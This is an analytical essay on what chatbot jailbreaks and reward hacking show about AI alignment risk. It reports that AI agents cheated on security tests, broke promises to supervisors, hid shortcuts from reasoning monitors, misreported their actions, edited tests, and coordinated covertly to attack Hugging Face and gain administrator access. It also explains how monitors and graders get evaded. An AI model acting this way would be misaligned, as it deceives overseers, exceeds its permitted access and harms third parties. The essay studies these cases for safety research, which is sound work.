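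The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has described what such an agent would weigh up. It might want the power that it could get by going rogue, meaning by seeking power in ways its developers don't permit. Against that, it might be fairly satisfied with its permitted options, dislike the methods involved, or fear the consequences of failing. A simple version of this says that the agent breaks the rules if

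p × G > (1 − p) × L + I.

Here p is the chance that the attempt succeeds, G is how much better success would be than the best permitted option, L is the loss if the attempt fails, and I is the agent's aversion to the method. Suppose p is 70%, G is 10 and L is 20. The left side is 7 and the right side is 6 + I. If the plan involves lying and I is 3 for lying, the agent stays within the rules. But if another plan works equally well without a lie, I is zero for that plan, and the agent goes ahead. This is another example of the nearest unblocked strategy, in which the safeguard is one of the agent's own motives.

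Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares usually assume that p is close to 1, because they imagine an AI with so many ways to take over that it runs little risk of failing. He expects that developers can close off enough options for AI systems of intermediate ability that the risk of failure and the AI's aversion to the method both matter.

In the same formula, L is usually close to zero for someone jailbreaking a chatbot, since a failed prompt costs a fraction of a cent, though the attacker may eventually lose an account. The attacker also has no aversion to the method. Hughes and colleagues could therefore make up to 10,000 attempts at each request. An agent can't search this way if its developer would shut it down or retrain it after the first failed attempt. It would have to find a working plan by thinking, or by practicing somewhere its developer isn't watching. A jailbreak that takes thousands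 of visible failures to find is therefore weak evidence of what such an agent could do, though one that works on the first attempt is stronger evidence.

Byrnes also objected that the optimists' evidence comes from language models. *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* describes a different kind of AI that learns more like a brain, changing its own weights as it works. Even thorough test results would start to go out of date as soon as such an AI learned something new. Belrose replied that developers could include this learning in their experiments. She said her arguments hold for nearly any AI whose internal connections developers can adjust directly. Developers could also interrupt its reasoning, make it explain itself in ordinary language, or return it to an earlier state.

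If Byrnes is right, his objection applies to both sides, because an AI that works very differently from a language model might share neither ChatGPT's good behavior in ordinary conversations nor its weaknesses. Byrnes said that for future AI trained much like today's language models, he found both the optimistic and the pessimistic arguments plausible.

### When one model trains another

A search for weaknesses in an AI's safeguards can happen even if the AI has no lasting goal. FAR.AI, a research organization, argued in 2023 that many plans for aligning AI already involve such a search. In these plans, a "helper" model trains or checks a main model, as the reward model does in RLHF. If the reward model overrates some kinds of bad reply, training will tend to produce those replies. The reward model is then in the same position as a chatbot under attack, with the training process as the attacker.

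FAR.AI's researchers didn't think this process had to be clever. They cited attacks on KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any human. A program trained specifically to beat KataGo won 97% of its games against a superhuman version, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. KataGo can look further ahead by examining more positions, but a later attacker still won 76% of its games when KataGo examined 10 million per move, far more than the few thousand needed for strongly superhuman play. KataGo should have been unusually hard to exploit, because Go has exact rules and a clear winner, and KataGo had trained by playing against opponents.

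Reward models have shown similar weaknesses. Some have given high scores to gibberish, so developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Training then tries to maximize the average of

r(reply) − β × log(P(reply) / P₀(reply)).

Here r is the reward model's score, P is the probability that the chatbot gives the reply, P₀ is the probability that it gave the reply before this training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training finds the best possible solution, the odds between any two replies change as follows:

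odds after = odds before × e^(difference in score / β).

Suppose the reward model mistakenly scores a nonsense reply 9 points higher than a sensible one, and the original model was a billion times less likely to write the nonsense reply than the sensible one. If the penalty's weight, β, is 1, training multiplies the odds of the nonsense reply by about 8,000, which still leaves it more than 100,000 times less likely than the sensible reply. If β is 0.3, training multiplies the odds by about 10^13, making the nonsense reply about 10,000 times more likely than the sensible one. The reward model makes the same mistake in both cases, but the weaker penalty increases the optimization pressure enough for that mistake to determine which reply is more likely.

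Real training may not find this solution. It can reward only replies that the model produces, and a model will almost never produce a one-in-a-billion reply by chance. Training has to reach such a reply through a series of replies that each score a little better than the last. Attackers who use feedback to search for jailbreaks work the same way.

Repeated jailbreak attempts have an even closer parallel. Instead of training the chatbot further, a developer can have it write N replies and keep the one that the reward model scores highest. Hughes and colleagues did much the same when they sent N versions of a request and kept one that worked. The developer wants a good reply rather than a harmful one, but as N grows, the chosen reply is also more likely to be one that the reward model has overrated.

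FAR.AI's researchers rated each alignment plan, by judgment rather than measurement, on whether the main model would be able to exploit the helper and whether it would have an incentive to. They rated RLHF medium on ability and high on incentive, so its overall risk was high. They rated training a model only to imitate people as less risky, because it gives the model little incentive to fool anything. In another plan, a model that imitates people answers hard questions by breaking them into parts and passing these to copies of itself. The model would know a lot about its own weaknesses, but it would do better by avoiding questions that trigger them, so they rated the risk as medium. This agrees with Pope's point that a weakness matters less when the system has a reason to avoid it.

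One critic replied that a reward model only has to be right, on average, about the replies the chatbot is currently giving, not about every possible reply. If the chatbot starts to exploit a mistake, people will mark down the bad replies and correct the reward model. A reward model with more weaknesses would need more corrections, which would make training more expensive but still workable. The critic added that RLHF seemed to need fewer corrections as models improved.

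FAR.AI's side accepted that the chatbot is what matters in the end, so a flawed reward model does no harm if training still leads to good behavior. But the number of corrections could be enormous if people had to find most of the mistakes one at a time, and they can't correct a mistake they don't recognize. This is a more serious problem when developers want the model to go well beyond human ability than when training brings out something it can already do, because the model then needs much more training and people are worse at judging the results. Marks had a similar concern. If a reply that looks good to human judges scores higher than one that is good, training will favor looking good, however well the model understands what people value.

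This reply to Pope is stronger than the one about agents with lasting goals, because it doesn't depend on what an AI wants. RLHF already has a search, a target that can make mistakes, and a score that rewards exploiting them. As with jailbreaking, almost nothing is lost when an attempt fails, which makes exploits easier to find. But the reply concerns models that score other models, and someone can jailbreak a chatbot without showing anything about the reward model that trained it. Jailbreaks are still relevant because chatbots and reward models are usually both neural networks that learned from a limited set of examples.

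*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) extends the comparison by treating jailbreaks, reward hacking and loss of control as problems with a common cause. According to the paper, developers patch each specific attack, but many similar ones remain. This may well be true of the defenses, but it doesn't show that the three problems are equally likely, because the remaining gaps do harm only if something searches for them.

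### Do strange inputs predict ordinary behavior?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current training methods would give a superintelligent AI strange goals that nobody intended. The book's online supplement mentions that today's models act in alien ways when given exotic inputs like jailbreaks, and suggests that this behavior is a reasonable guide to how an AI would act once it was smarter and in a different environment.

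Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) disagreed in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They had a stake in the question because they run Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They argued that jailbreaks reveal little about future AI because there is no reason to expect that its inputs will be chosen adversarially. They also pointed out that millions of people use AI every day in situations that never came up in training, and rarely if ever catch a model plotting against humanity.

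Yudkowsky and Soares have answered a similar objection, that strange behavior in extreme cases shouldn't matter much. They wrote that a superintelligent AI would "constantly be in situations that are radically unlike its training environment", because it would be more intelligent and have more options. Inputs that are exotic today could then be common for it.

The two sides are extrapolating from different measurements. Jailbreaks measure how badly a model behaves on the worst inputs someone can find, while everyday use measures how it behaves on typical ones. The argument is about how a model would behave in new situations that nobody chose in order to make it fail, and neither measures that directly. The robot experiments by Sun and colleagues come closer. Models refused far less often when they controlled a robot, even with little or no adversarial prompting. That supports Yudkowsky and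 Soares on how easily good behavior can fail in a new setting. But the models were going along with a user's dangerous request and showed no sign of strange goals of their own.

Barnett and colleagues also went too far in saying there is no reason to expect adversarial inputs. FAR.AI had argued that governments and other well-funded attackers would want to exploit any highly capable AI, perhaps with AI systems of their own. The inputs would then be adversarial, although the danger would come from the attackers' goals.

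Carlsmith's view lies between the two. He finds it plausible and frightening that current methods produce AI systems with alien motives, but he doesn't think it follows that these systems will behave catastrophically. Image-recognition programs also work in a somewhat alien way. An attacker can fool them with changes that wouldn't fool a person, yet they can still be reliable enough for practical use, including on pictures unlike those in their training. An alien motive guarantees odd behavior on some inputs, but it is dangerous only if it makes the AI seek power against people's wishes on inputs the AI will actually get.

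He illustrated this with two AIs, one that values honesty and one that values "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that matched honesty throughout its training. The two will disagree about some unusual cases, just as two honest people might, but the second AI won't necessarily tell a dangerous lie.

Whether the difference matters depends partly on how the AI uses the concept. Recognizing a cat in an unfamiliar photo requires only a fairly good idea of what cats look like. Creating the most catlike image possible requires a more accurate idea, because the search will favor images that the concept mistakenly rates as very catlike. Carlsmith hopes that AI systems can use rules like "don't lie" as filters that reject bad options, rather than as quantities to maximize. Small errors in the rules should then do less damage.

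This is a good distinction, but it does little to protect a filter that something else is optimizing against. A chatbot's refusal training is also a filter, and it works well on ordinary requests but much less well when an attacker selects requests that get past it. If an agent ranks its plans by how much money they make and then discards the dishonest ones, it is partly selecting for dishonest plans that its filter misses. Carlsmith recognizes this problem and expects it to be worst for AI systems with ambitious long-term goals and many ways to pursue them. He would rather build AI that follows instructions and takes on such goals only when someone asks it to.

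He also questioned whether a more capable AI must suddenly face unfamiliar situations. Developers could increase its abilities while it had no opportunity to do serious harm, then test and train it at its new level before giving it more freedom. He thought people who count a model's strange failures as evidence that alignment is hard should also count its successes in new situations as evidence that it's easier. Jailbreaks are a biased sample because people collect and publish them for being failures.

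### When the comparison holds

The arguments about reward models and the arguments about agents describe different searches, so it helps to compare each with a jailbreak separately:

| | Outside attacker | Training against a reward model | Agent evading its own constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who searches? | A person or program outside the model | The training process | The AI |
| Over what? | Prompts | Model weights, and so replies | Plans and actions |
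| For which goal? | A forbidden answer | A high score | The agent's task or a longer-term goal |
| With what feedback? | Refusals, partial answers, sometimes gradients | A score for each reply | The results of its actions, and its own predictions |
| What does a failed attempt cost? | Very little, or eventually an account | Almost nothing | Possibly shutdown or retraining |
| Who can stop it? | The company, with blocks, bans and patches | The developer, by stopping the run or correcting the scores | The developer, if it notices in time and the agent can't prevent it |

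Jailbreaks are a good guide to the other two searches if four conditions hold. Something has to compare many options and keep the ones that score best. Options the safeguard doesn't cover have to score better than the permitted ones. The safeguard has to have weaknesses like a chatbot's, which is more likely if it is also a neural network trained on examples. And the search has to get enough feedback to find those weaknesses before anyone fixes them.

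A chatbot answering an ordinary question doesn't meet the second condition, because it gains nothing by breaking a rule. Pope was right about that case. Training against a fixed reward model can meet all four. If people keep correcting the reward model, the fourth depends on whether their corrections keep up with the search, and they can fall behind once the replies are too difficult for them to judge. An agent meets the second condition if breaking a rule helps it achieve its goal. It may still fail the fourth if its developer is watching and one failure would end the attempt.

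Developers can deliberately make the fourth condition harder to meet. FAR.AI recommended keeping the main model from sending queries to the models that check it, and not using the results of those checks in training, so that the main model gets no direct feedback on what the checks miss. Some feedback can still reach the model through the developer, who has usually spent a lot on it and won't want to discard it after one bad result. A developer who keeps retraining until a model passes, without fixing the cause of the problem, is in effect searching for a model that the check misses, even though nobody is trying to defeat the check. If the check catches 95% of unsafe models and each result is independent, the chance that an unsafe model has passed within 14 attempts is 1 − 0.95^14, or about 51%.

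## Do AI systems find loopholes in their own objectives?

A model is reward hacking when it scores well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. Reward hacking bears on the older arguments more directly than jailbreaks do, because Pope's point that users supply the pressure doesn't apply to it.

### A higher score and a worse answer

Finding out how far a developer can trust a reward model would normally take a huge number of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with one large "gold" reward model. This model compared 100,000 pairs of replies, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models to predict its choices. They then optimized a language model against one of the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

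They tried reinforcement learning and best-of-n, which means keeping the highest-scoring of n replies. With both, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose for a while and then fell. Two formulas fit the gold scores well:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d measures how far the model's replies have moved from what it would have written before optimization, and is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The constant α reflects the benefit of optimizing, and β reflects the damage, which grows faster than the benefit as d rises. For best-of-n, d² = log n − (n − 1)/n, so d grows slowly with n, much as the bits of selection did for repeated jailbreak attempts.

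Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. These values are invented, but they give the typical shape:

| Replies to choose from | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these constants, a developer should stop at about 148 replies. Choosing from 60,000 gives a worse reply than choosing from ten, and at about 24 million the gold score would fall back to zero. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using runs of up to 1,000 replies, then found that it also fit runs of up to 60,000.

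Gao and colleagues mostly attributed the fall to replies that were unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Simple random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall, because a higher score would then still mean a better reply on average.

Larger reward models and more training data both reduced the damage, but a penalty for moving too far from the original model only had the same effect as stopping earlier. Gao and colleagues also calculated the effect of collecting new human feedback and retraining the reward model k times along the way. Under simplifying assumptions, this adds β × d × log k to the final gold score, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount. They didn't test this and expected the formula to fail for large k. *Revisiting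 scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues also found no explicit law for the amount of feedback, which a developer could use to decide how much to buy.

Overoptimization also happens without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on human preferences, with quality judged by GPT-4. Correcting for the known bias toward long answers didn't prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse. We would expect this if optimization moved to the nearest unblocked strategy, although a correction can also fail for other reasons.

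In these experiments, the selection procedure did the searching. The language model got better at producing whatever the procedure selected, but it wasn't trying to fool anything. The gold score peaked at almost the same d with 6 billion parameters as with 1.2 billion, so the larger model didn't exploit the proxy more. That comparison covers only two sizes, and Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might fail for models capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model.

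### Learning to side with the grader

A model that scores well may be doing what its developers want, or whatever it expects the grader to reward. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separated them by changing what a model believed about its grader. The study used versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from four stages of a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

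The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them further on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one thing and users or OpenAI's leadership prefer the opposite. The other copy's documents swap these preferences. None of the documents describe how an AI behaves, so a difference between the copies should come from whose preference the model follows.

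Some of the preferences were trivial, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones, while choices between the other parties changed much less. The trend was clear on some tests but uncertain on others.

Another test was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, then either keep its word or use the tool to finish the task. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

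| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise early in training and multiplied them by about 68 late in training. A second test, about falsifying reports, gave a similar result. Before reading any of the documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as in the 87% case, so the documents about an honest grader made it behave much better. This helps a developer who can build such a grader, but the model's honesty then depends on its belief that honesty is rewarded.

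In this experiment, training had reinforced a tendency to follow the grader, and the model didn't have to look for a loophole because it had learned from the documents what the grader rewarded. Versions of the model from the same run did look for loopholes in other tests designed to bring this out, searching for or reading the grading program in up to a third of attempts.

Højmark and colleagues also examined two models that had learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problems when Redwood Research trained them on coding tasks. On one measure of coding style, one of these models shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The other shifted by 15 points, compared with 2. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so practice with one kind of loophole seems to have made both models more responsive to their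 graders' preferences in general.

The o3 result comes from one training run, and the method needed a lot of adjustment before it gave reliable answers. The result also may not hold for other developers' models. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, an informal research update from Google DeepMind, traced most safety-relevant behavior in Gemini models to the original training text and to imitation of example conversations, rather than to reinforcement learning. The two findings are compatible, since reinforcement learning could affect one company's models more than another's.

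A model can also hold back because it believes someone is watching. OpenAI published reasoning from a model that had been told not to use code. The model considered using code anyway because there might be no penalty, but it obeyed after concluding that its actions were visible. In Carlsmith's terms, the chance of getting away with using code was too low.

### Cheating during a test

A model can also look for loopholes after training. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, describes tests in which a model must find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated computer system. The rules allow hacking, but only of the target and only by certain means. AISI counted it as cheating when a model went outside the task's scope or did something prohibited to reach the goal by a shortcut. None of the prompts told the models to cheat.

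All five models tested, from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. That would be 67 of the 475 runs per model reported in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). AISI used another language model to detect the attempts and thinks it missed some, so the true rates are probably higher. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that weren't the target, and probed the testing software for the answer. Some tried several of these in one run.

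The most persistent attempt came in a test that was impossible to solve because AISI had set it up wrongly. The model wrote a program and ran it on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems. This set off a security alert and did no damage, so the safeguard held against an AI that was looking for a way around it. AISI thought the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems.

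Here the model itself searched for loopholes, though training may have made it more inclined to do so. AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and concluded that the details of its training mattered a great deal. But the rate of attempts is a poor measure of their quality, since a more capable model could try to cheat just as often and succeed more.

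When asked afterward, the models didn't always report the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. In some cases they may have misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning wasn't much more helpful, since it often left out the cheating. Sometimes the reasoning included a discussion of whether an action would be cheating, and the model then took that action.

### An attack to learn how the scoring worked

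The largest known case began as another cybersecurity test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to leave one another messages, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records and reported that about 1,200 agents had used the message board (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

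Many of the agents had tasks that a mistake had made impossible. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the expected answer to any task without solving it. But they had read a paper about the test and thought the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. They spent the next few days looking for ways to fool the scorer, change the test or tamper with the records of their own actions.

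As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up the check that the agents believed was in place, and the agents could have gotten perfect scores by submitting the answers they already had. That belief deterred them from cheating the easy way, but it also led them to look for a much more harmful way.

The investigators had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It labeled about 60 as mainly trying to understand the scorer or get its code, and about 30 as mainly looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. Nobody checked these labels closely, and the two motives overlap, since old records might also reveal how the scorer worked. Still, 97 of the 100 showed some interest in the scorer.

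The agents divided the search for a loophole among themselves and shared what they found. Some ruined their own chances at the task to run experiments for the others. Wijk and colleagues thought that even long-running agents of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved some of the results alone. During the period they studied, though, the group never found a general way to fool the scorer.

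The agents often recognized that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical concerns only occasionally changed their actions, as when one agent vetoed a plan to email a stranger for access to data. A few considered alerting a human, but none tried to.

The investigators weren't asked to find out how the agents came to behave this way. OpenAI has said agents used unauthorized message boards during training as early as May. If that helped them score well, training would have reinforced it, and the agents in July would have been repeating something that had worked before as well as searching for something new.

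OpenAI's first repair didn't last. The agents' heavy use of an internal system had caused an outage on July 4, and the company found that some agents had gained administrator access. It worked to fix the flaw and switched to a fresh copy of the system, which erased the agents' messages. Tests resumed on July 7, and by the next day agents were leaving messages again, because this needed only ordinary permissions. By July 13, some had administrator access again.

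### Which fixes held?

A penalty can fail because it targets the evidence of a loophole rather than the loophole itself. During one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026) reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who relied on the written reasoning would then have missed more than a third of the shortcuts.

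Suppose a shortcut earns 10 points, an honest solution earns 7, and the penalty for mentioning a shortcut is 5. A model that takes the shortcut and mentions it earns 5, but one that takes it silently still earns 10, so training favors silence. The silent shortcut is the nearest unblocked strategy. The model doesn't need to plan any deception to arrive at it, because training only has to reinforce replies that happen not to mention the shortcut.

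Now suppose the penalty applies to the shortcut itself, and a detector catches a fraction q of all shortcuts, whether or not the model mentions them. A shortcut is then worth 10 − 5q on average, which is less than an honest solution if q is above 60%. If the penalty is 20 instead of 5, q only has to be above 15%. An imperfect detector can therefore be good enough if the model can't easily learn which shortcuts the detector misses. A larger penalty also makes false alarms more harmful, because they teach the model more strongly to avoid legitimate methods that look suspicious.

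Google cited the accident as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. It did better with Gemini 4 Argon, which Dragan and Popa said rarely tried to game its grading during training. The model also didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit that behavior.

Developers can also use inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that a shortcut is acceptable, so that taking it doesn't teach the model to defy them. This leaves the shortcut in place. Højmark and colleagues described the method as a partial remedy because it can still lead to bad behavior in other situations.

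A simpler measure is to stop giving models tasks they can't do. AISI's most persistent cheater had an impossible task, and so did most of the OpenAI agents that first went looking for ways to cheat. When a task is impossible, a model can only earn a good score by cheating. Checking every task is hard, though, because even experts can't always tell whether a software flaw is exploitable.

These remedies all work better if a developer can tell whether a model behaves well or only pleases its graders. Højmark and colleagues think this will get harder, because training has nothing to penalize when a model correctly predicts what the grader will reward. Anthropic has found signs that Claude Fable 5 keeps track of its grader even when it writes nothing about the grader. When researchers suppressed the internal activity involved, the model's behavior changed and its training score fell, which suggests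 it had been using this information.

### The five claims again

The case against safeguards had five parts, and jailbreaks and reward hacking support them to different degrees:

| Claim | Jailbreaks | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards leave gaps | Strong support | Strong support, for reward models, penalties and test rules |
| Search finds the gaps | Strong support, sometimes at a high cost | Strong support, both in training and during tasks |
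| More search finds more | Strong support, with diminishing returns | Good support for more selection, little for more capable models |
| The AI does the searching | Almost none, since people choose the goal and start the attack | Good support, on tasks that people assigned |
| People can't correct failures in time | Weak, since patches have raised the cost | Mixed, since some fixes failed quickly and others worked |

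Jailbreaks provide better evidence about the effect of more search than loopholes in AI systems' own objectives do. Researchers have measured this effect over thousands of jailbreak attempts and hundreds of pairs of models, and more capable attackers did better. Gao and colleagues showed that selecting more strongly for a fixed reward model's score eventually does harm, but neither their comparison of two model sizes nor AISI's of five models showed that capability makes the problem worse. The Hugging Face attack suggests that many agents can find more together than one can alone, though it is a single case.

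Reward hacking adds the most support to the fourth claim, that an AI will do the searching. AISI's models and OpenAI's agents looked for ways around the rules without being told to, because it would help them with their task. This is close to Yudkowsky's story, in which programmers also chose the goal and the AI found its own way to meet it. In the earlier example, proving the first three claims raised the chance of all five to 64%. If this evidence also raised the fourth from 80% to 95%, the total would be 76%.

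People had asked these models to hack something, so breaking in was already normal in that setting, which probably made the attacks more likely. That doesn't explain the broken promises in the o3 experiment, or the models that edited tests on ordinary coding tasks. But in all of these cases, the models were trying to get a good result on the immediate task. The cases don't show whether a model would take similar risks for a longer-term goal, and METR's investigation didn't cover whether the agents would have done anything more harmful.

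The fifth claim may be harder to judge for reward hacking than for jailbreaks. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot knows it worked and often posts the result, which helps the company fix the flaw. A successful reward hack looks like good work, and the model may not mention it even when asked. AISI reviews its test records by hand and knows of no cheating that has inflated its published results, but it expects these reviews to become less effective as models improve.

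## What did alignment writing before 2022 foresee about chatbot jailbreaks, and what did it miss?

If alignment writers predicted jailbreaks, that is better evidence for their ideas than an explanation they gave afterward. But it's easy to read a prediction into an old text once you know what happened. The warning that optimizers find loopholes fits jailbreaks, but also tax avoidance and Lenat's warships. It would even have fit a world in which chatbots were hard to fool and only trading programs misbehaved.

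If a prediction had probability q of coming true even if the theory behind it was wrong, its success can multiply the odds of that theory by at most 1/q, the largest possible likelihood ratio. This limit is about 1.1 for a theme that would have looked right in nine out of ten possible futures, and 10 for a detailed forecast with a one in ten chance of coming true by luck. So it matters whether a text described who would attack an AI and how.

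In a MIRI research agenda, Taylor et al. (2016) expressed a view typical of alignment writing at the time, that a safety method is unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends on a system's "inability to come up with a particular strategy". Refusal training has a similar weakness, since it can fail when someone comes up with a new kind of prompt. But Taylor et al. were concerned with strategies that the AI itself might find, so they at most loosely anticipated jailbreaks.

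### Security problems first

Paul Christiano, who later ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, made a more specific prediction in a 2016 post. He argued that controlling AI and securing it are basically the same problem, and that the technical difficulties would probably appear first in a security context. He expected people to engineer situations that make AI systems fail, which would expose weaknesses before they caused trouble on their own. He thought this applied even to an AI with slightly wrong values, because the error was most likely to matter in a situation someone had set up to exploit it.

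This prediction fits chatbots well. The public learned about the weaknesses of refusal training from people who attacked it, more than three years before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. But the prediction is less accurate for research systems. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) described a program that got a high score in a boat-racing game by going the wrong way, catching fire and hitting other boats. So AI systems were finding loopholes in their own objectives before anyone jailbroke ChatGPT.

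Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, hoped that Christiano was wrong, because he didn't see how anyone could make an AI robust to inputs chosen by an adversary. The two ways he knew to secure a computer system were to prove it secure and to find its weaknesses before an adversary did. He thought that proving an AI secure would be very hard, and that searching for weaknesses couldn't protect it from an adversary even slightly smarter than its defenders.

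Christiano replied that he would be satisfied with an AI that could withstand any adversary no smarter than the best AI people could build with the available computing power. He suggested using red teams to find inputs that cause catastrophic failures, then training the AI on those inputs. Wei Dai worried that another AI might find kinds of weakness that the red team couldn't, and that people, who would have to teach the red team what counts as a catastrophe, would not recognize every catastrophe themselves.

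Red-teaming has since become standard practice, and both doubts have held up fairly well. Random search found no way past the classifiers that UK AISI later broke with a new search method, so a red team that relied on random search would have thought the classifiers were secure. Judges also disagree about which answers are harmful. But red-teaming has been more useful than one might expect from Wei Dai's argument, because it has helped companies make universal jailbreaks much harder to find.

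Christiano accepted that an AI might always fail on some inputs. His goal was to make those inputs harder to find, so that the AI would very probably behave well on anything an attacker could easily produce. If each round of improvement made a bad input ten times harder to find, six rounds would make it a million times harder. Developers now measure safeguards in a similar way, by the effort it takes to find a jailbreak. Christiano also warned that his method wouldn't fix weaknesses that came from the learning process. Many jailbreaks exploit such weaknesses, for example refusals that affect only the first few words of a reply.

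Another commenter found some of Christiano's examples convincing but doubted the general rule, because an AI could have ways to fail that no outsider can trigger. It might misbehave only when it sees a certain password, which an attacker wouldn't know, or two different files with the same hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. Such pairs exist but are practically impossible to find, so testers could attack the AI for years without seeing it fail. The commenter also thought Christiano was assuming gradual progress. A defense that stops people from talking a supervisor into something harmful might not stop an AI that suddenly became far more capable than those people.

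The events of July 2026 partly support both sides. OpenAI's agents started inside the company's computers, unlike someone typing prompts into ChatGPT. But they gained administrator access through a flaw, as a human intruder would have tried to do.

### LeCun, Pace and the case for patching

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, LeCun (2019) and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that intelligence alone doesn't create a drive to dominate. Stuart Russell and others disputed this on Facebook, in an exchange preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell described a robot whose only reward is for fetching coffee. Like Soares's broom, it would have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive.

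LeCun replied that designers would have to be incompetent to build such a machine without a way to add new terms to its objective when it behaved badly. He expected mistakes, as with early jetliners that lost their wings, but thought people would fix them. His example was Facebook, which had stopped maximizing clicks and later dropped time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell thought the example supported his own view, because Facebook had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people.

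LeCun also predicted that a machine designed only to neutralize a dangerous superintelligent machine would win every time if both had similar computing power, because, he argued, specialized machines always beat general ones. Classifiers are a rough test of this idea, since they are specialized models that guard a more general one, though they mostly oppose a human user and not a hostile machine. They have worked well with far less computing power than the models they protect, but UK AISI's attack shows that they don't win every time.

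The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio raised a more technical problem with LeCun's suggestion that AI systems could set objectives for other AI systems, much as one neural network can learn to spot another's fakes. Bengio answered that networks used as critics tend to be biased, and that training a generator against a fixed critic doesn't work because the generator ends up producing one narrow kind of output. Three years later, Gao and colleagues measured a similar problem when they optimized a language model against a fixed reward model. Bengio based his fairly specific warning on ordinary experience with neural networks rather than on arguments about superintelligence.

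Two months after LeCun's article, Ben Pace replied in *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* that anyone who patches a flaw and then relaxes is assuming that no optimizer more powerful than human civilization will look for similar flaws. He compared this to running an insecure government computer system, where an adversary may already be inside by the time anyone notices the problem. But Pace thought LeCun disagreed with people who worried about AI mainly because he doubted that anyone could usefully discuss safe designs for human-level AI before knowing how to build it.

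LeCun came closer to describing how chatbot companies operate, while Pace came closer to describing the loopholes that remain after they patch their models. But Pace was writing about optimizers stronger than all of humanity, so a student rewording the DAN jailbreak prompt can't show whether he was right. Jailbreaks do little to settle the dispute, because both men could have expected the early years of chatbots to look roughly as they did.

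Pace came closest to describing chatbot users when he mentioned Google, which had to become expert in security because people kept manipulating its search rankings. There too, ordinary people looked for inputs that would make a company's software serve their purposes instead of the company's.

### Others were already attacking language models

Machine-learning researchers had been studying adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a system err, for years before ChatGPT. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) used gradients to search for a short sequence of tokens that would cause the same error when added to almost any input.

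One test used programs that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Adding a single word cut their accuracy from about 90% to less than 1% in cases where it did follow. The researchers also found text that made OpenAI's GPT-2 language model produce racist statements after harmless user input. The text was found using a version with 117 million parameters and also worked on one with 345 million. The researchers warned that people could share such text widely, letting anyone attack a model without access to its weights.

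The trigger attack on GPT-2 was an accurate preview of the automated jailbreaks that Zou and colleagues found in 2023 with a similar search. The main difference is that GPT-2 had no refusal training, so the trigger didn't have to defeat a safeguard. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) reported triggers that were harder to detect because they looked natural to people.

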